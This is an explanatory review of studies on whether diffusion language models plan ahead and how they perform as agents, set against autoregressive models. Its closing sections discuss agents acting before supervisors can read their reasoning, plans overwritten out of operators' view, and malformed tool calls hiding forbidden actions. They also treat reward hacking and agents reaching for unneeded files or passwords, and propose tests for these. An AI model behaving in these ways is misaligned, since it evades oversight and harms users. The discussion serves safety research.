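Ye and colleagues' explanation is that masked training makes the hard steps easier to learn. An autoregressive model always has to predict the first line of a solution from the problem alone. A diffusion model is sometimes given some or all of the later lines when it predicts the first, so it can learn the connection in easier pieces. They also gave difficult tokens extra weight when training the diffusion model, but it still solved 87.3 per cent of the four-number problems without any reweighting.

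Filling in the whole solution in one pass lowered accuracy from 91.5 to 75 per cent with four numbers, and from 46.6 to 12.7 per cent with five. We would expect this from the two-city example. The longer the chain of steps that have to fit together, the more accuracy falls when the model writes them all at once.

These results don't show that an ordinary chatbot can't plan. Each model learned a single puzzle, and *LaDiR* (2025) points out that the Countdown model is a small specialist, not a general-purpose language model. The autoregressive model also had to write its solution directly, without first trying out ideas. An autoregressive model can make up for its fixed order by writing more. In a related game where four numbers must make 24, GPT-4 solved 7.3 per cent of problems when it answered directly and 74 per cent when a hand-designed search program let it try several approaches and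 backtrack. The diffusion model solved 76 per cent, using far fewer tokens.

### Imagining the next moves in chess

A chess player has to choose a move based on the positions that will follow. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes DiffuSearch, a chess program that chooses moves this way. Given the board, it starts with blanks for its own move, the resulting board, the opponent's reply, the board after that, and so on for four moves in total. It uses 20 denoising steps to fill in all the blanks, then plays the first move and discards the rest.

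The training examples came from online games, with the moves replaced by the ones Stockfish, a very strong conventional chess program, would choose for each side. Ye and colleagues used data from 10,000 games to compare DiffuSearch with a network of the same design that predicts only the next move. They also tried adding an explicit tree search to ordinary networks.

| Player | Chose Stockfish's move | Rating |
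|---|---|---|
| Predicts only the next move | 22.1% | 1075 |
| Ordinary networks with tree search | 27.3% | 1186 |
| DiffuSearch | 41.3% | 1728 |

A lead of 653 rating points corresponds to winning about 98 per cent of the points in a match. Stockfish was rated 2689, so DiffuSearch was still far from the best play.

Ye and colleagues then changed what the program had to predict. When it predicted future moves without the boards in between, it chose Stockfish's move only 15.1 per cent of the time, worse than when it predicted no future at all. When the future moves in its training examples were random but the boards followed correctly from them, it reached 39.5 per cent, close to the full method's 41.3. When both the moves and the boards were random, it reached 22.7. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning what moves do to the board, which makes DiffuSearch a world model and a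 player in one network. Its foresight was limited, since the fourth move it predicted was legal only about half the time.

An autoregressive model trained on the same future lines reached 27.4 per cent, but it wrote its current move before the future ones, so they couldn't affect its choice. It would be fairer to compare against a model that writes out possible lines before choosing a move, as a chatbot does when it reasons in words, and the main comparison doesn't include one.

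DiffuSearch comes close to choosing an action for its consequences, since it works out the move and its effects together. But it learned which moves to prefer by imitating Stockfish, which is a planner, just as the data for Diffuser's block-stacking came from a planner. If the rules changed so that the checkmated player wins, DiffuSearch would keep trying to checkmate its opponent unless it was retrained. Because Stockfish chose the best replies for both sides in the training data, DiffuSearch isn't trained to predict a co-operative opponent, which is a mistake that a guided planner such as Diffuser can make.

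### Working backwards from the goal

DiffuSearch's results don't show how a diffusion model looks ahead, and a simpler task suggests that it may not need to. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (Trainin, Abend and colleagues, 2026) describes small models trained to find paths in star-shaped graphs, where several arms lead away from a centre. Suppose one arm runs from the centre through A and B to G, another runs through D and E to H, and the goal is G. At the centre, nothing nearby shows whether A or D is the right first step, so a model that writes from left to right has to trace the whole arm before it writes anything. Starting from G, the only route is through B and A to the centre.

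Both kinds of model could solve such problems almost perfectly, but the autoregressive ones needed far more training examples as the stars got larger, and sometimes failed even with the maximum of 50 million examples. Trainin and colleagues recorded which position the diffusion model filled at each step and found that it usually worked from the goal back to the centre.

They then changed the task to check whether this order was the reason. When both kinds of model had to write the path backwards, they needed about the same number of examples. The same happened when they had to name only the first step from the centre, which left the diffusion model no later steps to fill in first.

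Trainin and colleagues conclude that the diffusion models had found a shortcut instead of learning to look ahead. The autoregressive models' internal representations carried more information about how far each point lay from the centre, so by this measure they represented the graph better. Still, people often plan backwards from a goal too, and a system that does so reliably can find plans, whatever the method is called. The shortcut is also flexible. In a graph with choices at both ends and a known point in the middle, the diffusion model worked outwards from the middle.

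Generating output in blocks limits how far a diffusion model can plan ahead. When Trainin and colleagues split a ten-step path into two blocks, the model filled the first block forwards and only the second one backwards. Filling many positions at once also reduces accuracy. On paths of 20 points, the model got 99.96 per cent of positions right when it filled one at a time, 99.6 per cent with two, 75.6 per cent with four and 35.6 per cent with eight. A fast commercial model that fills many positions per pass in long texts may therefore have little of the advantage that these experiments found.

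Trainin and colleagues also compared full-sized models, and DiffusionGemma did best on Countdown and Sudoku. The models differed in size and training, so this comparison is weaker evidence about diffusion than the small experiments. DiffusionGemma did much worse than the others at planning trips between cities, largely because the scoring program couldn't read its answers.

### Leaving "therefore" until later

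The freedom to choose the order seems to be a disadvantage in ordinary reasoning, which is more open than a puzzle, where every part must fit a fixed answer. *The Flexibility Trap* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three diffusion language models, including LLaDA and Dream, on mathematics and programming problems. Each model solved the problems both by filling in its most confident tokens first within blocks of 32 and by writing strictly from left to right.

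With one attempt per problem, the free order often did as well as left-to-right writing or better, but with many attempts, left-to-right writing solved more problems. When LLaDA had 1,024 attempts at each programming task in HumanEval, it solved 21.3 per cent of the tasks only when writing from left to right, and 0.6 per cent only when writing in the free order. Larger blocks, which give the model more freedom over the order, made the results steadily worse.

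Ni and colleagues trace this to words such as "therefore", "thus" and "since". A left-to-right model has to choose one of these before it generates what follows, so different attempts take the argument in different directions. A model that can fill in words in any order leaves these until later, because its predictions for them are uncertain. By the time it returns to them, it has filled in the text after them, and only one word still fits. The argument's direction then depends on whichever later words the model predicted most confidently.

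The test measures how many problems a model can solve at least once. This matters for reinforcement learning because training can only reinforce solutions that the model sometimes finds. Ni and colleagues trained LLaDA to write from left to right during reinforcement learning, then let it go back to filling in several tokens at a time. It solved 89.1 per cent of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A diffusion model trained this way would have learned to reason while writing from left to right.

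*Think First, Diffuse Fast* (2026) found a similar division between tasks. Giving a diffusion model a short plan, written in words by an autoregressive model, improved its multi-step reasoning but made it worse at Sudoku. Seeing both sides of a blank helps most when the parts of an answer constrain each other, but it doesn't seem to replace working out an argument in order.

### When the answer settles

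Li and colleagues studied when LLaDA arrives at its answers to GSM8K problems. At every denoising step, they checked the network's top prediction for the positions where the final answer would appear, even if those positions were still blank. They counted only the problems that LLaDA eventually got right.

With the usual low-confidence remasking and blocks of 32, the correct answer was the top prediction within the first quarter of the steps in 7.9 per cent of cases, and within the first half in 24.2 per cent. With a single block and positions filled in random order, the figures were 88.5 and 97.2 per cent. The answer tokens also changed less often than the reasoning tokens. *Just on Time* (2026) notes that predictions often become stable well before the last step.

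The order of filling greatly affects when an answer appears. In the random-order runs, the answer was usually there when three quarters of the text was still blank. This is a reason not to assume that each line of the finished solution led to the next, or to treat its wording as a record of how the model found the answer. The written reasoning may still have contributed, because the tokens already in place may have been the ones that mattered. The early answers also don't fully distinguish diffusion models from autoregressive ones, which could represent an answer internally before writing it.

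In another version of the experiment, Li and colleagues placed the word "Answer:" near the end of the text before LLaDA began. With the usual remasking, the correct answer became the top prediction within the first quarter of the steps in 59.7 per cent of cases, up from 7.9 per cent without the added word. The word contained no information about the problem and only marked where the answer would go. The network could use that marker because it predicts each blank from the text on both sides.

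### A chosen ending is not a chosen effect

Some of this evidence supports the commenter in the 2022 discussion who thought that generating a whole output together would make long-range planning more likely. In Countdown, chess and the star graphs, the early parts of the output depended on the later ones, which is much of what people mean by a plan. For these tasks, whole-output generation is no less plan-like than writing word by word. For ordinary reasoning, and for answers longer than a block, the evidence shows no clear planning advantage for diffusion models.

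Planning a text is still different from having a goal in the world. Suppose a diffusion model writing a letter to a landlord settles the closing request first, then writes an opening that supports it. If the landlord threw away every letter unread, and nothing in the prompt mentioned this, the model would still write the same letter. So by Kenton and colleagues' test, it did not choose its words for their effect on him, even though it planned how they fit together.

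The ability to start from the end makes it easier for an operator to choose the last line and let the model fill in what comes before, just as Diffuser's designers overwrite the last state of a plan with a destination. Suppose the last line is "and so she agreed to sell the house". Every line before it then serves an outcome that the operator chose. But the model writes the owner's lines as well as the buyer's, so it can reach the ending by making her unusually easy to persuade. The planner that treats a coin toss as its own choice makes the same mistake. If the operator used the buyer's lines on a real owner, she might refuse at the second sentence. The rest of the conversation would then be useless, and someone would have to give the model her reply and ask it to write again.

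## Diffusion language models tested as agents

An agent program automates the exchange between a language model and the world. The model writes a short thought and an action, such as a web search. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, until the model finishes the task or runs out of turns. This process is similar to a robot's replanning loop, and in both the program supplies the goal every turn.

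### Back to the same cabinet

*The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows* (Lu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four diffusion models and two autoregressive ones in such a loop. All six had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The tasks included 134 household jobs in a text simulation called ALFWorld, 90 science experiments and 112 tasks in a simple grid world, and the models had up to 30 turns for each. A separate test required the models to call software tools in an exact format. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed.

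| Model | Type | Household | Science | Grid world | Average | Tool tasks over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-8B | Autoregressive | 76.1 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 45.0 | 12.5 |
| Ministral-8B | Autoregressive | 45.5 | 13.3 | 36.6 | 31.8 | 4.0 |
| LLaDA | Diffusion | 5.2 | 1.1 | 16.1 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Dream | Diffusion | 0.7 | 0.6 | 8.9 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Fast-dLLM v2 | Diffusion | 3.3 | 0.7 | 5.4 | 3.1 | 0 |
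| dLLM-Var | Diffusion | 0.7 | 0.0 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 0 |

The diffusion models rarely came close to completing their tasks. On a measure of partial progress, LLaDA averaged 16.4 per cent, compared with 62.1 per cent for Qwen-8B. The diffusion models did somewhat better at single tool requests, where dLLM-Var got about a third right.

The diffusion models fell into retry loops, which Lu and colleagues define as three or more identical actions in a row, far more often than the autoregressive models did. In one household task, Fast-dLLM v2 had to find a pan. It went to cabinet 1 and saw a bowl and a plate. It went to cabinet 1 again, and the simulator reported that nothing happened, but it then went there a third time. Before each move it wrote the same thought, that it should start by checking the cabinets.

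In the tool tasks, the diffusion models often wrote calls that the program couldn't read. When a user asked for the song "Shape of You", Fast-dLLM v2 output the right function and title but put stray quotation marks and colons between them. Three simple repair programs together corrected only 14 of 100 sampled outputs.

Lu and colleagues blame parallel generation for both problems. They argue that in an autoregressive model, a new observation directly affects every word that follows it, whereas a diffusion model uses context from both directions, which dilutes the observation's influence. They also argue that filling in many tokens at once makes a strict format hard to follow. This is plausible, because a model that fills in an opening and a closing quotation mark independently can mismatch them.

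Their explanation of the retry loops is less convincing. Fast-dLLM v2 generates text in blocks from left to right and uses context from both directions only within a block, but it did no better than LLaDA. Fast-dLLM v2 and Dream were both converted from Qwen2.5, which the study did not test, so we can't tell how much ability either model lost in the conversion.

Some of the failure came from the procedure for choosing tokens, not from the network. When Lu and colleagues switched Fast-dLLM v2 to a procedure called Deferred Commitment Decoding, its success rate on household tasks rose from 3.3 to 10.4 per cent, and its accuracy on one set of single tool calls rose from zero to 30.7 per cent. Both scores are still well below Qwen-8B's.

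The study's main limits, which Lu and colleagues acknowledge, are that it covers only a few small models and that none of them was trained for these tasks. The researchers also could not properly run two harder agent tests, because most of the tasks were too long for the diffusion models' context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once).

The diffusion models failed as agents but were more useful as parts of an agent built on another model. Qwen-8B completed 28.4 per cent of the simulated tasks when given only its most recent turns, 34.9 per cent with its own running summary of earlier turns, and 40.5 per cent with summaries written by LLaDA.

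### Changing the goal

Qiu, Mower and colleagues (2026), in *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?*, offer another explanation of the retry loops, building on Ni and colleagues' finding that diffusion models put off uncertain words. After a failure, the next action is uncertain, but the model can copy the failed action with high confidence because it is already in the text.

To test whether the goal still affects the choice of action, they took 208 points in ALFWorld where an agent had got stuck. At each point, they compared a model's preference for the failed action with its preference for a sensible alternative, then repeated the comparison with ten other task descriptions. Qwen's preference between the two actions switched in 44.4 per cent of cases, but LLaDA's switched in only 6.6 per cent. On average, LLaDA favoured the failed action whatever the task.

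This is close to a direct test of agency, and it is the best evidence in these studies for the suggestion that diffusion models are less agentic. However, the researchers tested only points where an agent was already repeating itself, so the result is weak evidence of how LLaDA responds to goals at other times. In addition, a Qwen model picked the alternative actions, which may have favoured Qwen.

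Qiu and colleagues describe the problem with a formula:

observed probability of an action ∝ (probability without the bias) × exp(ε),

where ε depends on the situation and the action but not on the goal. Suppose an agent is looking for a pan and has just found only a bowl and a plate in cabinet 1. Without the bias, it would go back to cabinet 1 with probability 0.2 and try the stove with probability 0.8. If it were looking for a bowl, the probabilities would be 0.6 and 0.4. Now let the bias multiply the weight of cabinet 1 by 20. The agent looking for a pan then goes back to cabinet 1 with probability 4 / (4 + 0.8), or 83 per cent. The agent looking for a bowl does so with probability 97 per cent.

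Their remedy instead scores each action by how probable it makes the goal. If the two goals are equally likely to begin with, the probability that the pan is the goal is 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.97), or 46 per cent, given a return to cabinet 1. Given a trip to the stove, it is 84 per cent, so the stove scores higher. The bias favours cabinet 1 under both goals, so it can't change which action is better evidence for the pan. An agent that picks actions in proportion to these scores tries the stove 64 per cent of the time, up from 17.

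A diffusion model can estimate such scores without extra training. The program blanks out words in the task description and measures how well the model fills them in from the situation and the proposed action. Qiu and colleagues tried this on LLaDA and a newer model, iLLaDA, in 16 combinations of model, benchmark and amount of randomness. Using the scores raised the success rate in 13 combinations and reduced repetition in all 16. LLaDA's best result on household tasks rose from 8.7 to 16.2 per cent. The agents still failed most tasks, but changing the program around the network made their actions depend more on the goal.

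### Training both kinds of model on the same recordings

Zhen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DLLM Agent*, trained a diffusion model and an autoregressive model, each with 7 billion parameters, in the same way on the same recordings of agents at work. During training they blanked out parts of only the next action and left the history intact, since a working agent always has the full history. They then put each model into the same research system, in which a planner divides up a question and other agents search the web, read pages and write up the findings.

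The test used 110 questions from BrowseComp-zh, a set of Chinese-language questions that require several searches, with at most 15 turns per question.

| Measure | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Turns per question | 14.8 | 13.0 |
| Tool calls per question | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| Runs with an unreadable tool call | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| Runs that set out an overall plan | 38% | 62% |

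The diffusion agent also finished more than 30 per cent faster, although nothing in its training rewarded short runs. It made more formatting errors but could often correct them on a later turn.

Zhen and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model plan differently. On questions where each search depends on the one before, the autoregressive agent got 20 per cent right and the diffusion agent 10. The diffusion agent did better, with 24 per cent against 12, when an answer had to meet several conditions at once. This agrees with the Countdown and Sudoku results, but the samples are small. An accuracy of 15.5 per cent is 17 questions out of 110, and 24 against 12 per cent fits 6 right answers out of 25 against 3. When the researchers removed either of their two training adjustments, accuracy fell to 14.5 per cent, a difference of one question.

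The diffusion model's training also included ordinary next-word prediction, weighted half as heavily as filling in blanks, and autoregressive agents had produced the recordings. The study therefore doesn't show how a diffusion model would behave if it had learned agent work without next-word prediction or autoregressive agents' recordings. It does show that a diffusion model can do as well as an autoregressive one in the same loop, at least on a test where both usually fail.

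### Rewriting only the part that failed

The ability to fill in blanks should help an agent most when one part of its plan goes wrong. *Plan-and-Patch* (Kumar, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around this idea. A diffusion model writes a complete plan, and a separate autoregressive model, Qwen3-8B, carries it out.

One test task is to make pink concrete powder in TextCraft, a text game based on Minecraft recipes. The plan is to fetch a pink tulip, turn it into dye, fetch sand, fetch gravel, and combine them. Each step names an action and its expected result. If the plan fails, Qwen3-8B reads the record of what happened, picks the steps that need changing and explains what went wrong. The program replaces those steps with twice as many blanks as they had words. The diffusion model then fills in as many blanks as it needs, using the steps before and after them as context.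 In the tests, the agent then restarted the task with the repaired plan.

The researchers compared DreamReasoner-8B, a diffusion model, with Qwen3-8B, an autoregressive model, as the planner. Without any training for the task, the models had to repair travel plans and schedules from a benchmark called Natural Plan. The diffusion model's repairs succeeded 53.7 per cent of the time, compared with 27.0 per cent for the autoregressive model, and most of the difference came from trips between cities. The autoregressive model was better at writing whole plans, succeeding 48.6 per cent of the time, compared with 33.0 per cent for the diffusion model.

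Kumar and colleagues then trained each model to write and repair plans for ALFWorld and TextCraft.

| Task | Diffusion planner | Autoregressive planner |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a plan, ALFWorld | 44.0% | 45.5% |
| Writing a plan, TextCraft | 63.0% | 66.0% |
| Repairing a plan, ALFWorld | 14.3% | 17.5% |
| Repairing a plan, TextCraft | 24.5% | 30.6% |

The diffusion model's advantage in repair had disappeared, although the benchmarks differ, so the results aren't directly comparable. One likely reason is that an autoregressive model can learn with practice to fill gaps, which a diffusion model learns from the start. The remaining advantage was speed. The diffusion planner wrote plans in 39 to 46 per cent less time, for example in 21.7 seconds instead of 40.2.

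The trained diffusion planner writes its plan from left to right in blocks of four tokens and fills in larger regions together only when it repairs the plan. The format of the plan affected success far more than the kind of model did. When the researchers retrained both planners to write numbered steps in ordinary prose, success at writing plans for ALFWorld rose by about 18 to 22 percentage points. The two planners had differed by at most 3 points at that task.

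### Diffusion agents on the market

Companies already sell diffusion models for use in agents. Inception recommends Mercury 3 for agents that use a web browser, search for information or answer customers, and argues that speed matters because an agent waits for the model at every step. In its announcement, Inception quotes a customer, TinyFish, whose web agent completed half of 50 tasks on live websites with Mercury 3, reportedly more than with GPT-6.1-Sol. This was one customer's small test, published by the seller, but the agent did far better than one that visits the same cabinet three times.

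The model page for inclusionAI's *LLaDA2.2-flash*, a successor to LLaDA, describes it as "agent-oriented" and lists tool use, long conversations and error correction among its purposes. The model can insert and delete tokens while it writes, so a correction doesn't have to be the same length as the mistake.

Other researchers are redesigning the agent loop to suit diffusion. *Metacognitive Decoding* (2026) describes DLLM-Searcher, a search agent trained on examples and then by reinforcement learning. It completes the tool call before the rest of its text, so the search can run while the model is still writing its reasoning. This saves time, but it also means the agent may act before a supervisor can read its reasoning.

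The agent in *DiffuPlan* (2026) revises its plan notes from earlier turns when new evidence arrives, whereas most agents only add to their history. An operator would have to save the old versions of the notes to know what the agent originally planned. The no-persistence thesis is also a poor fit for an agent that keeps a plan between turns and updates it.

### The argument from failure

Diffusion models' early failures at tasks such as finding a pan are weak evidence that they have no goals. A system can have a goal and be bad at reaching it. For example, a poor chess program still chooses its moves to win. The early results therefore give only weak support to the original suggestion that diffusion models might be safe because they make bad agents.

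One of the tool tests checked whether a model refrains from calling a tool when none is needed. Fast-dLLM v2 scored 99 per cent, against 68 for Qwen-8B. When a tool was needed, however, Fast-dLLM v2 scored only 5.6 per cent, against 94.4 for Qwen-8B. Lu and colleagues explain that many of its calls were so badly formed that the test did not count them, so its high score for refraining came from failed attempts to use tools, not from restraint.

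Qiu and colleagues' goal-swapping test is stronger evidence because it measures whether the goal affects the agent's choice, rather than whether the agent succeeds. But an agent that ignores its goal after a failure isn't necessarily safe. Going back to a cabinet does no harm, but an agent that resends a payment after an unclear reply could empty an account.

The weakness also does not look permanent. A different decoding procedure and the reverse scoring each reduced it. Training seems to have reduced it much further, though the evidence is indirect because Zhen and colleagues did not report how their diffusion model performed before its agent training, and the models that failed in the earlier study were different. Developers who sell agents have a strong incentive to remove this kind of weakness, so it is not a reliable safeguard.

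The loop and the training probably supply most of the agency. The loop supplies the goal, the tools and the results of each action, and the training supplies examples of how to use them. With both held nearly fixed, replacing an autoregressive model with a diffusion model did not change the number of correct answers. In *Plan-and-Patch*, the system as a whole pursues the goal, but the diffusion model only writes and repairs plans. An autoregressive model takes the actions, detects failures and determines what needs changing.

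The training thesis fits these agents less well the more their training depends on the results of actions. Zhen and colleagues' model only imitated recordings, with no reward for results, so it may meet the thesis's condition much as Diffuser does. Kumar and colleagues kept a recorded plan as an example only if it achieved the goal when they carried it out, and they used their own planners' failures to create repair exercises, so the results of actions helped determine what the model learned. With reinforcement learning, as in DLLM-Searcher, those results directly affect what the model learns.

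### Differences that the agent studies did not measure

Models that succeed equally often aren't necessarily equally safe. The four studies measured success, speed, repetition and formatting errors, among other things. They don't report whether diffusion and autoregressive models with the same training differ in the failures that worry safety researchers most, including reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend), goal misgeneralization, and the pursuit of subgoals nobody asked for, such as getting access to more files than a task needs.

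A difference in either direction is plausible. A model that can settle the end of an action sequence first might find a loophole that pays off only after several steps. A model that barely responds to feedback might never find it. The unreadable tool calls could also hide bad behaviour, because a forbidden action that fails to run may not show up in the results.

Zhen and colleagues' pair of models would be a good starting point for a test. Researchers could train both by reinforcement learning on tasks with a flawed scoring program and count how often each exploits the flaw. To test for goal misgeneralization, they could train both in simulated kitchens where the pan is always in cabinet 1, then move the pan and see whether the agents look for it or just go to cabinet 1. To test for unrequested subgoals, they could leave unneeded files or passwords within the agents' reach and see whether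 the agents access them.

The two models would have to be about equally good at the intended tasks. Otherwise the weaker one might exploit fewer flaws only because it is less capable overall, and the test would repeat the argument from failure. Researchers would also need to try several block sizes, since a diffusion model that writes four tokens at a time is too similar to an autoregressive one to provide much evidence about generating whole outputs.
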